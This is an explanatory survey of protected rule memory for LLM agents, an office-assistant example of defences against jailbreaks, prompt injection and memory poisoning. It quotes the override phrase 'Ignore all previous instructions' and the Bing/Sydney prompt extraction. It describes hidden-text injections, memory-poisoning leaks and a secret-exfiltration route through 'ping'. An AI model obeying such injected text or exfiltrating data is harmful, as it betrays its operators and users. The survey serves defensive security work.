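# Protected rule memory as a defence against prompt injection and jailbreaks

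## What protected rule memory is and why rules get overridden

Protected rule memory is storage for an AI system's standing rules that ordinary input cannot change. The idea applies to systems built on large language models, which take in text and produce text. It matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a file store. The operator (whoever runs the system) usually writes the rules in plain language. The model receives them along with user messages and text from web pages and documents, some of it written by people who want the model to break the rules.

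Attackers have two main ways to override a model's rules: jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Protected rule memory is a proposed defence against both. It keeps the rules in a protected tier that user input, retrieved text and the model itself cannot change. Text that enters for a single turn or task (ephemeral input) stays outside that tier.

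Suppose an office assistant reads an employee's mail, looks up documents and sends messages. The employer has given it one standing rule, never to send email outside the company's domain. An employee asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's contract for a colleague. The supplier has hidden an instruction in the contract, in white text on a white page, telling the assistant to also forward the whole correspondence to an outside address.

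The contract can't change the rule if the rule is stored in a file that the assistant has no permission to edit. But the file has no effect on a language model until something copies its text into the model's input, where the rule loses its protected status.

### One sequence of tokens

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) divides a deployed system's memory into three kinds. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which stay fixed during ordinary use. The second is the context, which holds the conversation and whatever else the product includes in the current prompt. The model can use this material only while it fits in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. The third consists of logs, profiles and documents stored outside the model, and the product puts selected parts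 of them back into the prompt. A protected tier belongs to this third kind. Text moves in and out of it through the harness, the ordinary code around a model that assembles its context, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents of the OpenClaw type, open-source assistants that people run on their own machines, process a message. When a message arrives, the harness fetches the session's history and any relevant long-term memory. It combines these with the agent's identity and descriptions of its tools to make a system prompt, the block of instructions at the start of the context. The harness gives the model a list containing the system prompt followed by the user's message. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list and gives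 the whole list back to the model. By the time the office assistant decides whether to send anything, the email rule, the employee's request and the supplier's contract are all entries in that list.

That list reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a documentation page that covers the gpt-35-turbo model, gives a full example in which one string contains a marker that opens the system's turn, the operator's instruction, a closing marker, another opening marker, the user's question and so on. The markers offer some protection because, as OpenAI (2024) specifies, the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it, so a user cannot turn a message into a system message by filling in a different field. Once past that interface, though, a marker is just another token. No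 hardware enforces it, and any effect it has comes from the model's training.

That force can be measured, at least roughly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same in every case, the probe could learn only from differences in the activations caused by the marker.

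On a real conversation, the probe responded to the style of the text. In a short exchange about gardening, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers. Across four models, text written like a user's request still scored 76 to 88% as user text after the researchers relabelled it as tool output. The "system" score also fell steadily the later a token appeared, and extra system markers did not raise it again.

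The email rule sits between system markers so that it will outrank the contract, but this finding means the model may give the employee's authority to a sentence in the contract that reads like the employee's request. Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current systems. Developers also train models to rank their sources of instruction, which gives the markers more influence. Even so, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

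### Memory protection and database queries

Computer security has faced a similar problem before. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory, so an attacker who can slip data into the wrong place may get the machine to run it as code. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) traces prompt injection to the same design choice. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares it with memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to change values in a running program. Operating systems limit the problem with help from the processor, which enforces restrictions on memory regardless of its contents. Each running program gets its own region of memory, which other programs cannot access, and data execution prevention makes a given region available either for reading and writing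 or for running instructions.

A protected tier can use the storage half of that arrangement unchanged, because a rule file can have the same read-only permissions as any other file. The comparison fails when the harness copies the rule into the context, where nothing separates it from the contract. The supplier doesn't need to alter the rule, because adding his own text may be enough to override it. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in one shared context. *Quine* (2026) describes a design that borrows more from operating systems. Each agent runs as a separate operating-system process, so hardware isolates the agents' memories from one another, and the harness passes instructions and data to the model through different channels. The design still offers only structural separation between instructions and data, not a complete guarantee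 of security.

The other comparison comes from databases. A website that pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command lets the visitor insert commands, an attack called SQL injection. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command with blanks in it and supply the values separately, so the database fixes the command's structure first and treats whatever fills the blanks as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security professionals not to expect the same fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate stage for identifying the command; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", where a deputy is a program with privileges that somebody less privileged can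 trick it into using on their behalf.

A second difficulty would remain even with a better model. A database should never execute a command it finds in a customer's surname, but an AI office assistant quite often should follow instructions it finds in a document, for instance when an employee tells it to "work through the checklist in Anna's email". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that agents often should take up new instructions as they work, but lack a deterministic way of deciding when that is safe. Even if an agent could separate commands from data perfectly, it would still need a way to decide whose commands to follow.

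The database comparison holds up better for the actions the model proposes. When the model proposes to send a message, the recipient's address is in a defined field, so a few lines of code can compare it with a list of permitted domains. This code is an action check, which runs outside the model and allows or blocks each proposed action according to fixed rules, regardless of what the contract says.

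### Where the idea and its names come from

Role markers started as a formatting trick. According to Ye and colleagues, an early model given the text "What is 1+1?" might have continued with another question, so people began writing "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the lines to get an answer. Developers later replaced these labels with formal markers inserted by software, and added more roles as needed, without an overall plan. The system prompt became the usual place for an operator's rules.

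Attacks on the system prompt followed quickly. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Williams-King and colleagues report that from September 2022 to July 2024, the sentence "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models. People on X used a version of it to make automated accounts draw a horse in text characters. In another version, a user asked Microsoft's Bing assistant what was written at the beginning of the document above. The assistant replied that its instructions were "confidential and permanent", then began to recite them, including its codename, Sydney. The attack worked without changing the stored prompt.

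The memory side of protected rule memory owes most to MemGPT, a 2023 system that applied an operating-system technique to language models. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, describes it as virtual context management, in which the system moves information between the small context window and a larger external store so that an agent can work with more than the window holds. MemGPT was designed for capacity, not security, but once memory has tiers, it is natural to ask who may write to each one.

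Phan's *Divided Focus* proposes a design with a command space, which carries authority, and data tiers, which do not. In its strictest mode, all incoming text starts as data and must pass an evaluation and be summarised before it can become a command. A looser mode puts the user's messages straight into the command space beside the system's instructions, which guards against hostile documents but gives little protection against a hostile user. Phan argues for this architecture, but nobody has yet built or tested it.

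Protected rule memory has no settled name. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agents' lasting memory, relies on "immutable stored blocks". It is also called read-only memory or pinned memory. The term "sacred memory" also circulates, but it has no identifiable paper or product as its source and is best taken as another informal name for the same thing.

### Three attackers

The people who might want the email rule broken have access to different parts of the system, so a defence that stops one of them may not stop another.

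A jailbreaking user talks to the assistant directly. For example, an employee about to join a competitor might ask it to send the client list to his private address and say that the IT department lifted the rule against this that morning. The harness cannot treat his messages only as data, because the assistant is mostly there to follow his instructions.

The document attacker plants text for the assistant to read later, when somebody else makes an innocent request, and never talks to the assistant himself. This is indirect prompt injection, and the supplier's contract is one example. David C gives another, in which a job applicant hides an instruction in his CV for the recruiter's software to approve him for interview. The defender has an advantage here, because the harness can record which text came from outside. David C passes on a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison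 and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. The office assistant would then have no access to the employee's mailbox while it handled the contract. The principle does much less against the jailbreaking user, whose legitimate privileges already include the mailbox.

Agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker who plants text in those notes (memory poisoning) can make the agent act on it in a later session. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on an agent built with Amazon's Bedrock service. A web page manipulated the agent's session summary so that the attacker's instructions were saved to memory with it. In later sessions, those instructions led the agent to leak the user's conversation history. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar attack on the "Memories"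 feature of ChatGPT's macOS app, after which the app sent all of the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker's server. Pirch and colleagues used a malicious add-on to write to the memories of three of the four agents they tested, and the test did not apply to the fourth.

Some protection against this consists only of written instructions. A prompt template from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, puts the agent's memory between two tags and adds a paragraph with a warning that the text may come from someone other than the current user and an instruction to treat it as reference material. That paragraph is itself a rule, and the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the memory.

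Of the three attackers, a protected tier most directly hinders the memory attacker, because he needs to write to storage and can't write to the tier. The other two don't need write access. The memory attacker can still write to the unprotected part of memory, which has to stay writable if the assistant is to learn anything about its user.

### Four questions about one rule

Whether the office assistant keeps its mail inside the company depends on four things, each of which can fail separately. Integrity means the stored rule is unchanged. Delivery means the rule is in the context when the model chooses an action. Obedience means the model follows the rule. Enforcement means something blocks a forbidden action even if the model proposes it.

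Suppose the assistant can edit its own settings, and planted text gets it to add an outside firm to the list of company domains. Integrity has failed, even though the altered rule arrives in the context on time and the model follows it exactly when it proposes a message to the outside firm. An action check will still stop the message if it has its own copy of the domain list, but not if it reads the same settings file. Pirch and colleagues manipulated the configuration of two of the four agents they studied, including one built with security as the main aim.

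Delivery of a rule to the model can fail even without an attacker. For example, after a session has run for hours, the harness may replace older parts of the context with a summary that omits the rule, even though the rule file is unchanged. A model that would have followed the rule might then propose to email the company's outside accountant. If there is a check, it blocks the message.

In the contract case, the stored rule is intact and appears in full at the start of the context, but the model disobeys it and proposes to forward the correspondence. Better storage would not have prevented this. Pirch and colleagues observe that the agents they studied keep their security guidance in text files, and that later context can override it because only the model interprets it.

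Gaps in enforcement are easy to miss because the model may behave well for months before one matters. For example, a check may cover the email tool but not calendar invitations, which also carry text to outside addresses. A gap can also do harm when the model follows the rule as written. The model may write to an internal mailing list that includes an outside contractor, and the check approves the message because the list's address ends in the company's name. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports a similar gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains but let the network command "ping" run without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and send them out as part of the address that "ping" looked up. The paper attributes the gap to the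 agent's ability to run shell commands with unrestricted arguments, whether or not its task needed them, and to the lack of any control that kept the contents of a secret file from flowing to an unknown domain. Pirch and colleagues found no working protection against unauthorised messages in any of the four agents they tested. Each could be made to contact outsiders, although its design assumed that it would only reply to people who wrote to it.

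Enforcement is the only one of the four that can still work when the model misbehaves, which is why *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that designers treat the model as untrusted and rely on checks outside it. That approach suits the email rule unusually well, because code can compare domains, but it does not suit a rule against revealing confidential plans. The paper lists translating rules from ordinary language into a form that code can enforce as an unsolved research problem. Until it is solved, rules like the one about confidential plans depend on the stored text reaching the model and on the model following it.

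## How a protected tier is built

A protected tier consists of storage and ordinary code in the harness, so an operator can add one to an existing model without retraining it. It needs a rule store, a list of the people who may change the rules, and provenance labels, which record the source and trust level of each piece of text. It also needs a step that assembles the context before every model call, an action check after the call, and an out-of-band channel, a route for genuine rule changes that does not pass through the text the model reads. The pseudocode below puts these parts in order for the office assistant. Its main loop simplifies a procedure that *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes for keeping rules in force during long tasks.

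```
on each turn:
    items  = label_by_source(messages, documents, tool_results)
    rules  = applicable_rules(RULE_STORE, user, request, tools)
    if tokens(rules) > RULE_BUDGET:
        stop_and_report()
    data   = shorten(items, DATA_BUDGET)     # never touches the rules
    action = model(rules + data + request)
    if allowed(action, RULE_STORE, user):
        run(action)
    else:
        block(action)

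on a rule change (administrators' console only):
    if signed_in_person in EDITORS:
        save_new_version(RULE_STORE, new_rule)
```

The model appears in only one of these lines, where it receives a copy of the rules and returns a proposed action. None of its tools can write to the store.

### The store, its editors and the labels

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keep active approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent cannot modify. They separate this store because an agent can alter both the files it handles and its own lasting memory, and because the harness cuts back the session's history when it undoes a failed run. Claude Code has a simple version of this for written rules. Anthropic's documentation describes a file of organisation-wide instructions that the IT department manages, which on Linux is in the system directory /etc/claude-code.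 Ordinary user accounts normally can't write to that directory, so an agent running under one of them can't either, but an agent running with administrator rights could.

A rule can be a sentence in a file, but Santos-Grueiro stores it as a structured record. The record has an identifier, an issuer, a scope and a priority, and separate fields for who may or may not do what, to which object, and on what condition. For the email rule, the record might name IT security as the issuer, the assistant as the subject, sending as the action and email as the object, with the condition that every recipient's domain is on the list of company domains. The harness can turn this record into a sentence for the model, and the action check can read the fields directly.

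The list of who may edit protected memory can be short, but it is difficult to keep the model from making edits, even on behalf of someone on the list. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' lasting memory, illustrates the difficulty with a defence that lets only the user's own messages into memory. The harness can apply this defence when separate code extracts the memories, because it can pass that code only the user's messages. When the model saves memories itself by calling a tool, the paper treats the defence as undefined, because an injected instruction can control what the model passes to the tool.

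A cruder restriction works in both cases. Once the session has read anything untrusted, the harness sets a flag and silently ignores every later attempt to save a memory until the session ends. This would irritate users of the office assistant. An employee who asks for a summary of the supplier's contract and then says "remember that I like short summaries" would find the next day that the assistant hadn't saved the preference.

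Screening incoming text is a poor substitute for restricting writes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a planted memory whose wording is indistinguishable from that of a genuine network policy. The harness can detect the attack only by comparing the entry with what the agent has authority to store. The argument is stronger for the rule store, where a false entry would carry the employer's authority in later sessions.

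The harness assigns a provenance label based on how text arrived and ignores any claims in the text about its source. If a supplier heads a paragraph of a contract "System policy", the paragraph is still labelled untrusted because it came through the document reader. Shah and Kathrotia attach the label as soon as a tool returns a result, because an attacker can plant fake source information inside the result. They cite a test by Kekatos and colleagues in which a single planted line defeated a naive source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to a call the harness had actually made fixed this weakness.

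Labels are harder to maintain when the harness rewrites text. Suppose it condenses nine internal emails and the supplier's contract into one summary. If the summary carries no label, the model may later mistake the supplier's words for the company's own notes. If the summary takes the lowest trust level among its sources, the contract makes the content of the nine emails untrusted too. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately, or keeping untrusted text out of the context and referring to it by a variable. *PerMIT* takes the second approach. Its main model can read text only from trusted memory and receives an opaque handle for the rest. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted part, and the user has to confirm before any of it reaches the main model.

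### Carrying every rule into the context

When the harness assembles the context, it doesn't yet know what the model will propose to do, so it can't know exactly which rules will matter. Santos-Grueiro has it err on the side of inclusion. The harness lists every kind of action that the available tools permit for this request, finds the rules that could govern each one, and takes them all:

A⁺(P, X, q) = ⋃ ApplicablePolicies(P, X, α), over all α in C(X, q)

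Here P is the store of rules, X is trusted information such as who is signed in, q is the request, and C(X, q) is the set of candidate actions. If the assistant has an email tool, the email rule goes into the context even when the employee asks only for a summary. Once the model proposes a particular message, the action check can determine which rules apply to it.

This step should preserve a property that Santos-Grueiro calls policy-carriage integrity. Every applicable rule must be present in the context. Its wording must be sound, meaning that it permits nothing the stored rule forbids, and it must stay bound to the same actor, object, action, condition and supporting evidence. As long as the rules fit in the space set aside for them, changing the untrusted content must not change how they appear. For example, the model should receive the same text of the email rule whether the supplier's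 contract is two pages long or two hundred.

In terms of the four questions about the email rule, this is a precise account of delivery. It also shows that delivery involves more than finding the rule somewhere in the prompt. A rule can fail to arrive intact in three ways:

- Eviction removes the rule altogether. If the employer's instruction came early in a long session and the harness treats it like any other message, it may drop the instruction to make room for newer text.
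- Semantic weakening leaves something that resembles the rule but permits more. "Send email only to addresses on the company's domain list" might come out of a summary as "take care with outside recipients", which a model could satisfy by taking care and sending the message anyway.
- Misbinding leaves the wording alone and changes what it refers to. An employee says "don't send this draft to finance", and after the harness has cut the older messages, "this draft" stands next to a different document. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by having rules refer to records by fixed identifiers, never by "this" or "the previous one". He keeps the category mainly for conceptual reasons, as it has the weakest support in his experiments.

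A summary can also make a rule stricter. A rule shortened to "Never send email" would keep the correspondence inside the company, but it would also stop the assistant from emailing colleagues. Santos-Grueiro counts this as a loss of usefulness, separate from the three security failures.

All of these failures can occur without an injected instruction. The outsider in Santos-Grueiro's threat model controls only the length, placement, repetition, timing and framing of their own text, and ordinary correspondence on a busy day can have the same effect. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that losing a rule reliably leads to a forbidden action. A model may behave well without being told to, for instance because a tool's description implies its proper use.

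### Room for the rules

Rules compete with other text because the context window is smaller in practice than its advertised size. Santos-Grueiro calculates the space that is really available as follows:

effective budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output

Fixed overhead covers the system and developer text, the descriptions of the tools and the final request. Reserved output is the space the model needs for its answer. As an illustration, take a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, an overhead of 20,000 and 8,000 reserved for output:

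128,000 − 20,000 − 8,000 = 100,000 tokens

Suppose the operator reserves 10,000 of these for rules and leaves 90,000 for data. The employee's request brings in 135,000 tokens of correspondence, one and a half times the space for data. The harness has to cut 45,000 tokens, and all of them come from the correspondence. Without the reservation, the email rule would be competing for the same 100,000 tokens as the supplier's contract. (An operator who keeps the rules in the fixed system text has already subtracted them as overhead and should not count them again.)

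Reserving space doesn't guarantee that the rules fit in it. A company with many policies and an assistant with many tools might have 12,000 tokens of applicable rules but only 10,000 tokens of space. Santos-Grueiro therefore adds a preflight test, in which the harness counts the tokens in the complete set of rules before calling the model. If the set is too large, the harness fails closed, meaning it stops. It may then split the task, ask for a larger budget, refer the matter to a person or block all actions that reach outside the system.

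Stopping is justified even when the rules are only 2,000 tokens over the limit, because every way of shortening them reproduces one of the failures above. Dropping the least important rule is eviction. Asking a model to condense the set risks semantic weakening, since the qualifications that make a rule long often make it precise. The task would then continue with no sign that anything was missing, whereas a stop is visible to the person waiting for an answer.

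Splitting the task will often be the easiest remedy, because the applicable rules depend on the available tools. The assistant could summarise the contract in a step that has no email tool and so needs no email rules, then send the summary to the colleague in a second step that has both the tool and the rules. The model reading the supplier's hidden instruction would also have no way to send email.

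Fail-closed assembly makes the system somewhat less available. The harness can stop because the operator has written too many rules, or because an elaborate format makes them too long when the plain text would have fitted. The outsider can't trigger a stop by sending a longer contract, because his text uses only the space for data. Santos-Grueiro compares his full design, ControlCapsule, with a simpler one that copies the applicable rules word for word and runs the preflight test. He claims no measured advantage for the full design. He considers the simpler one sufficient where the harness can identify the applicable rules reliably, keep their references clear and check actions elsewhere.

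The simple design is close to pinning, which exempts a rule from compaction and restores it word for word afterwards. Claude Code similarly reloads most of its start-up material automatically after compaction, according to Anthropic's documentation. Rules that a user gives in conversation need an extra step, because they start out as ordinary messages. Shah and Kathrotia propose that a model extract these rules from the user's turns before any untrusted text enters the context, so that an injected document can't influence the list. In their design, a model checks the summary for every pinned rule after each compaction, and if one is missing, fixed code either blocks the summary or repairs it. Injected text could also manipulate the checking model, so the harness records that model's prompt and answer for later inspection.

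### Checks and approvals

All of this preparation ends with text that the model may ignore, so the design still needs the action check.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a detailed example for programming agents. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into a fixed set of permissions. Each permission is a pair Cap[e, φ], where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the call's details, such as whether a file lies inside a certain folder. The harness runs a proposed call only if it matches the effect type of some permission and passes that permission's test. An agent that delegates work can pass on only permissions at least as narrow as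 those available for delegation.

In an example from Bouras and colleagues, one agent runs a project's tests and another edits its code. An attacker has planted a note in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and giving a new one that the attacker controls. The agent running the tests reads the note and may well treat it as true. If it tries to change the key in the source code, the harness refuses the edit, because that agent has no permission to write source files. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the edit, because the task involves editing source files.

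Bouras and colleagues tested this in 300 runs, with five repair tasks and five places to plant the instruction. The injected action went through in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under the three alternatives. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, at most four fewer than any alternative. It does not stop a permitted test command from running hostile code already in the project, or a permitted read followed by a permitted write from moving secrets. An injected instruction can also misuse any permission held by the agent that reads it. The office assistant needs permission to send email, so the protection from the email rule depends on how narrowly it restricts the recipient's address.

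Many deployed rules have no check behind them. Claude Code reads written instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's documentation describes as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a developer needs a separate control. Some controls are built in, such as a permission setting that denies a particular command. For rules that these don't cover, a developer can write a hook, a piece of code that runs before each tool call. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) found 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. Only about 4 to 16% of them matched a built-in control, depending on how close a match was required. For example, a setting can block the exact command in "Do not run rails credentials". No built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the built-in controls can match commands and file paths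 but can't read what is being saved.

Yan did not count hooks, so these percentages describe what developers get without programming. They also cover only the rules the search method found, and a manual reading of 50 complete files suggested that it found about two thirds. Both kinds of rule look the same on the page, and a developer who writes "never" gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it.

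Agent frameworks also offer little built-in support for rules about the values in a tool call. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit by Zuvic of three frameworks. All three control which tools a model is offered, but none checks the values in each call by default. An employer relying on those defaults could give the assistant an email tool or withhold it, but could not limit its emails to the company's domain without writing more code.

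Any fixed set of permissions will sometimes be too narrow for a task, so CapScope can ask the user to approve one additional permission. The user's answer goes to the harness through the out-of-band channel, so the model cannot approve its own request. In the office, a chat message claiming that IT has lifted the email rule would not change the store, however the model responded to it. IT would have to lift the rule at its own console. Bouras and colleagues switched approvals off in their experiment, so they did not measure how often users would approve something they shouldn't.

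### RAMPART and Divided Focus

RAMPART (Tomczak, 2026) also assembles the context from a protected store, but its main purpose is to control what the model reads and in what order. It divides instructions into blocks, each with a priority, a record of its source and author, and a flag that can mark it as non-removable. Only the author can remove a block marked this way, and only with an explicit override. Each block also gets a random address that changes every session. Tomczak compares this to address space layout randomisation, which operating systems use to put a program's memory in unpredictable places. A hidden instruction to delete the block named "email rule" would fail, because deletion requires an address that the attacker can't guess.

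The flag and the addresses protect the integrity of the stored rules, which the supplier's hidden instruction never tries to change.

RAMPART handles delivery differently from Santos-Grueiro's design. It adds blocks to the context in order until it reaches the token limit, then returns the context with a list of the blocks that did not fit. The calling program can check that list and stop, but RAMPART does not force it to. Tomczak describes no exemption from the limit for blocks flagged as non-removable, so a rule that nobody may delete could still be missing from the context. An optional filter could also leave out a rule, because it keeps only the blocks closest in meaning to the task. A rule about email domains may not seem close to "summarise this contract". Selecting security rules according to which tools are available is safer than selecting them by their similarity to the task.

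Tomczak tested the effect of order. He gave models up to 31 blocks of instructions for writing hardware control code, one of which required a call to an invented function. The models could pass only by reading that block and following it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, nearly always succeeded when the block was near the front, but its success rate fell sharply at about the seventh position, or about the twelfth when the task came before the blocks. Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, succeeded at almost every position. These results concern obedience, and they suggest putting security rules first, at least for small models.

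In another test, which comes closer to enforcement, the model called a tool in every attempt when the tool's description was in the context, and never after RAMPART removed it. Tomczak reasonably considers removing the description stronger than an instruction not to use the tool, but the harness should still reject calls to tools it has not offered, in case a model guesses the format. He reports no test of an injection attack on any part of the system, so the security value of the flags and random addresses is inferred from their design.

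Divided Focus, Phan's proposal for separating commands from data, would change the model itself. In its strictest mode, even the user's messages and the operator's system prompt start as data. The software that transmits the messages identifies candidates for promotion to commands, using markers that text inside a message can't imitate. Each candidate then goes through two gates. In the first, the model judges whether the text is trustworthy, without acting on it. Phan supports this gate with experiments by Koulakos and colleagues (2024), in which models that explained a text before acting on it were harder to mislead. The task in those experiments, however, was judging whether one statement follows from another. In the second gate, the model summarises the candidate, on the theory that this preserves a legitimate request but removes the exact phrasing of an attack.

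That second gate is awkward for protected rules because they would enter the command space only as summaries. The email rule would perhaps become "keep email internal", and it is unclear whether that covers the outside contractor on an internal mailing list. The original wording would stay in storage, where the model could look it up, but only as data, so the only version with authority would be a summary that might not be exact. Phan accepts some loss of precision in exchange for security, while Santos-Grueiro considers summarising one of the main ways a rule is lost.

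Divided Focus mainly tries to solve obedience, since a model built this way would not follow instructions it found in data. The gates would also protect the integrity of the command space. The design does not check proposed actions, so it leaves enforcement to other systems. The proposal is untested and would need a model that processes commands and data separately, which current models do not do. Sorting text by source before it reaches an ordinary model would make the context tidier but would not guarantee that the model ignores instructions in data. Phan notes that even the full design would let through false statements presented as facts, and that a malicious add-on would enter the command space directly, because add-ons are supposed to carry instructions.

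### Wrong rules, exceptions and editors

Protection makes bad rules just as hard to override as good ones. If the company buys another firm and nobody updates the domain list, the assistant will refuse to write to several hundred new colleagues, even if users explain the situation in the chat. They can't correct a typing error in the list that way either.

To make such a correction, an administrator has to update both the text of the rule, which the model reads, and the version that the action check uses. If only the text is updated, the model will propose messages that the check blocks, and if only the check is updated, the model may go on refusing messages that are now allowed. Producing both from a single record, as in Santos-Grueiro's design, avoids the mismatch, provided that code can express the rule.

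When a rule changes, the store also has to send the model only the current version, though it can keep old ones for auditors. An append-only store, where corrections are added at the end, prevents anyone from erasing a rule but also keeps outdated versions in memory. Shah and Kathrotia cite research by Zhou and colleagues in which agents with append-only memory did worse than agents with no memory when facts changed, while a system that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. Those entries were facts and not rules, but a model that receives both "never write outside the company" and "the new firm's domain is allowed" has a similar conflict to resolve.

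Sometimes a rule is right but someone needs an exception to it. Suppose the finance director wants the assistant to send one file to the company's outside accountant. Adding the accountant's domain to the list would permit every later message to it. A one-time approval is narrower, but the harness has to make sure the agent uses it only once. As Shah and Kathrotia explain, an agent that retries a step, delegates it or resumes after a crash can carry out a single approved action several times, even if each attempt uses a fresh single-use token. The remedy is to keep a lasting count, outside the prompt, of how often the agent has used each approval. If the count were part of the session's history, undoing a failed run would erase it and the approval would look unused.

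People also change their minds halfway through a task. If the finance director says that the accountant may still have the invoices but not the payroll, the harness should withdraw only the payroll permission. Shah and Kathrotia cite a method by Wang and colleagues that records which permissions depend on which part of an instruction, so that a revision cancels only the permissions it affects. On two tasks with three models, this method improved both the safety of the agents' actions and their success at the task.

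The designs differ in who can edit the rules. In Claude Code, the IT department controls the organisation-wide file, but a software project can have its own instruction file, which comes later in the context. Bouras and colleagues treat such project files as untrusted because any contributor can change them. RAMPART gives control over a block to its author, which may be another agent, so a supervising agent can write rules that the agents below it cannot remove. This is useful while the supervisor behaves well, but if it follows the hidden instruction in the supplier's contract, it could give those agents a harmful rule that they cannot delete.

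Letting only a few people edit the rules avoids that danger, but it gives attackers a reason to deceive those people. Neither Santos-Grueiro nor Shah and Kathrotia try to defend against a hostile operator, and their defences can also fail when an honest operator makes a mistake. If an administrator believes a forged message about a merger and adds the attacker's domain to the list, the rule changes for every assistant in the company, and the harness will deliver and enforce the new version.

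## What has been proved about protected memory and action checks

The property that a protected tier should have is called noninterference, and it goes back to work by Goguen and Meseguer in 1982. Take two runs of a system that receive the same trusted input and differ only in the untrusted text. Noninterference holds if the protected part comes out the same in both. For a protected tier, that part is the rule store and the set of actions that the check permits:

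Rules(t, u) = Rules(t, u′) and Permitted(t, u) = Permitted(t, u′), for all u and u′

Here t is the trusted input, such as the employee's request and any changes the administrators make. u and u′ are two versions of the untrusted text. For example, u might be the supplier's contract with its hidden instruction, and u′ the same contract without it.

The proof for the simplest design is short. In the pseudocode for the office assistant, only code that runs at the administrators' console writes to the store, so nothing in the contract can change the rules. The action check computes allowed(action, RULE_STORE, user). The contract can influence which action the model proposes, but the check's result for a given action depends only on the store and the user. Both equations therefore hold, as long as the code has no bugs and no other program can write to the store.

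The two runs may still differ in what the model proposes and in which permitted actions it takes. For example, noninterference in this sense would hold even if the hidden instruction made the assistant send a colleague a false summary.

Noninterference is also too rigid for much useful work. If an employee asks the assistant to reply to whoever sent the latest invoice, the assistant must take the address from an outside email, which noninterference would forbid. *PerMIT* likewise argues that blocking all influence from untrusted memory entries would also block legitimate tasks that depend on them. Most published proofs therefore establish a weaker property.

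### Signed entries

The easiest thing to prove is that nobody without permission has written a stored entry. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, does this with a keyed tag. When the agent saves an entry, a trusted server computes

τ = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

where ‖ joins the three items end to end and K is a secret key that the server keeps. HMAC is a standard function whose output, here 256 bits long, looks random to anyone without the key. Before an entry can enter the context, the harness checks its tag and discards the entry if the tag doesn't match.

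This stops an attacker who can write to the database, for example through a misconfigured cloud folder, but doesn't have the key. The attacker would have to guess the tag, and Sharma puts the chance of success at no more than 2⁻²⁵⁶. Altering an existing entry fails too, because the old tag doesn't match the new content. The tag can't prevent deletion, however, and an exact copy of an old entry still has a valid tag. A rule store that used this method would need a separate record of which version of each rule is current.

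Sharma also argues that some such record of origin is necessary. His first theorem says that no fixed filter that judges entries by content alone can guarantee safety, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant entry that contains a false claim. This supports restricting writes rather than screening text, but the theorem as stated is too broad. A filter that admits only exact copies of twelve approved sentences judges by content alone, and no attacker can get a thirteenth sentence past it. The proof applies only to filters that score relevance or look for suspicious wording. An exact-copy filter could work for a rule store, which is small, but not for an agent's much larger general memory.

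A legitimate user's entries get valid tags even when they are false, so Sharma adds a second component. The harness retrieves m candidate entries, draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those, and it repeats this several times. A judging model classes each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common class wins. If t of the candidates are false, the chance that a draw contains none of them is

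p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With 20 candidates, one of them false, and draws of five, p is 15/20, or 0.75. To win a majority of five runs, the false entry has to appear in at least three of them, and the probability of that is

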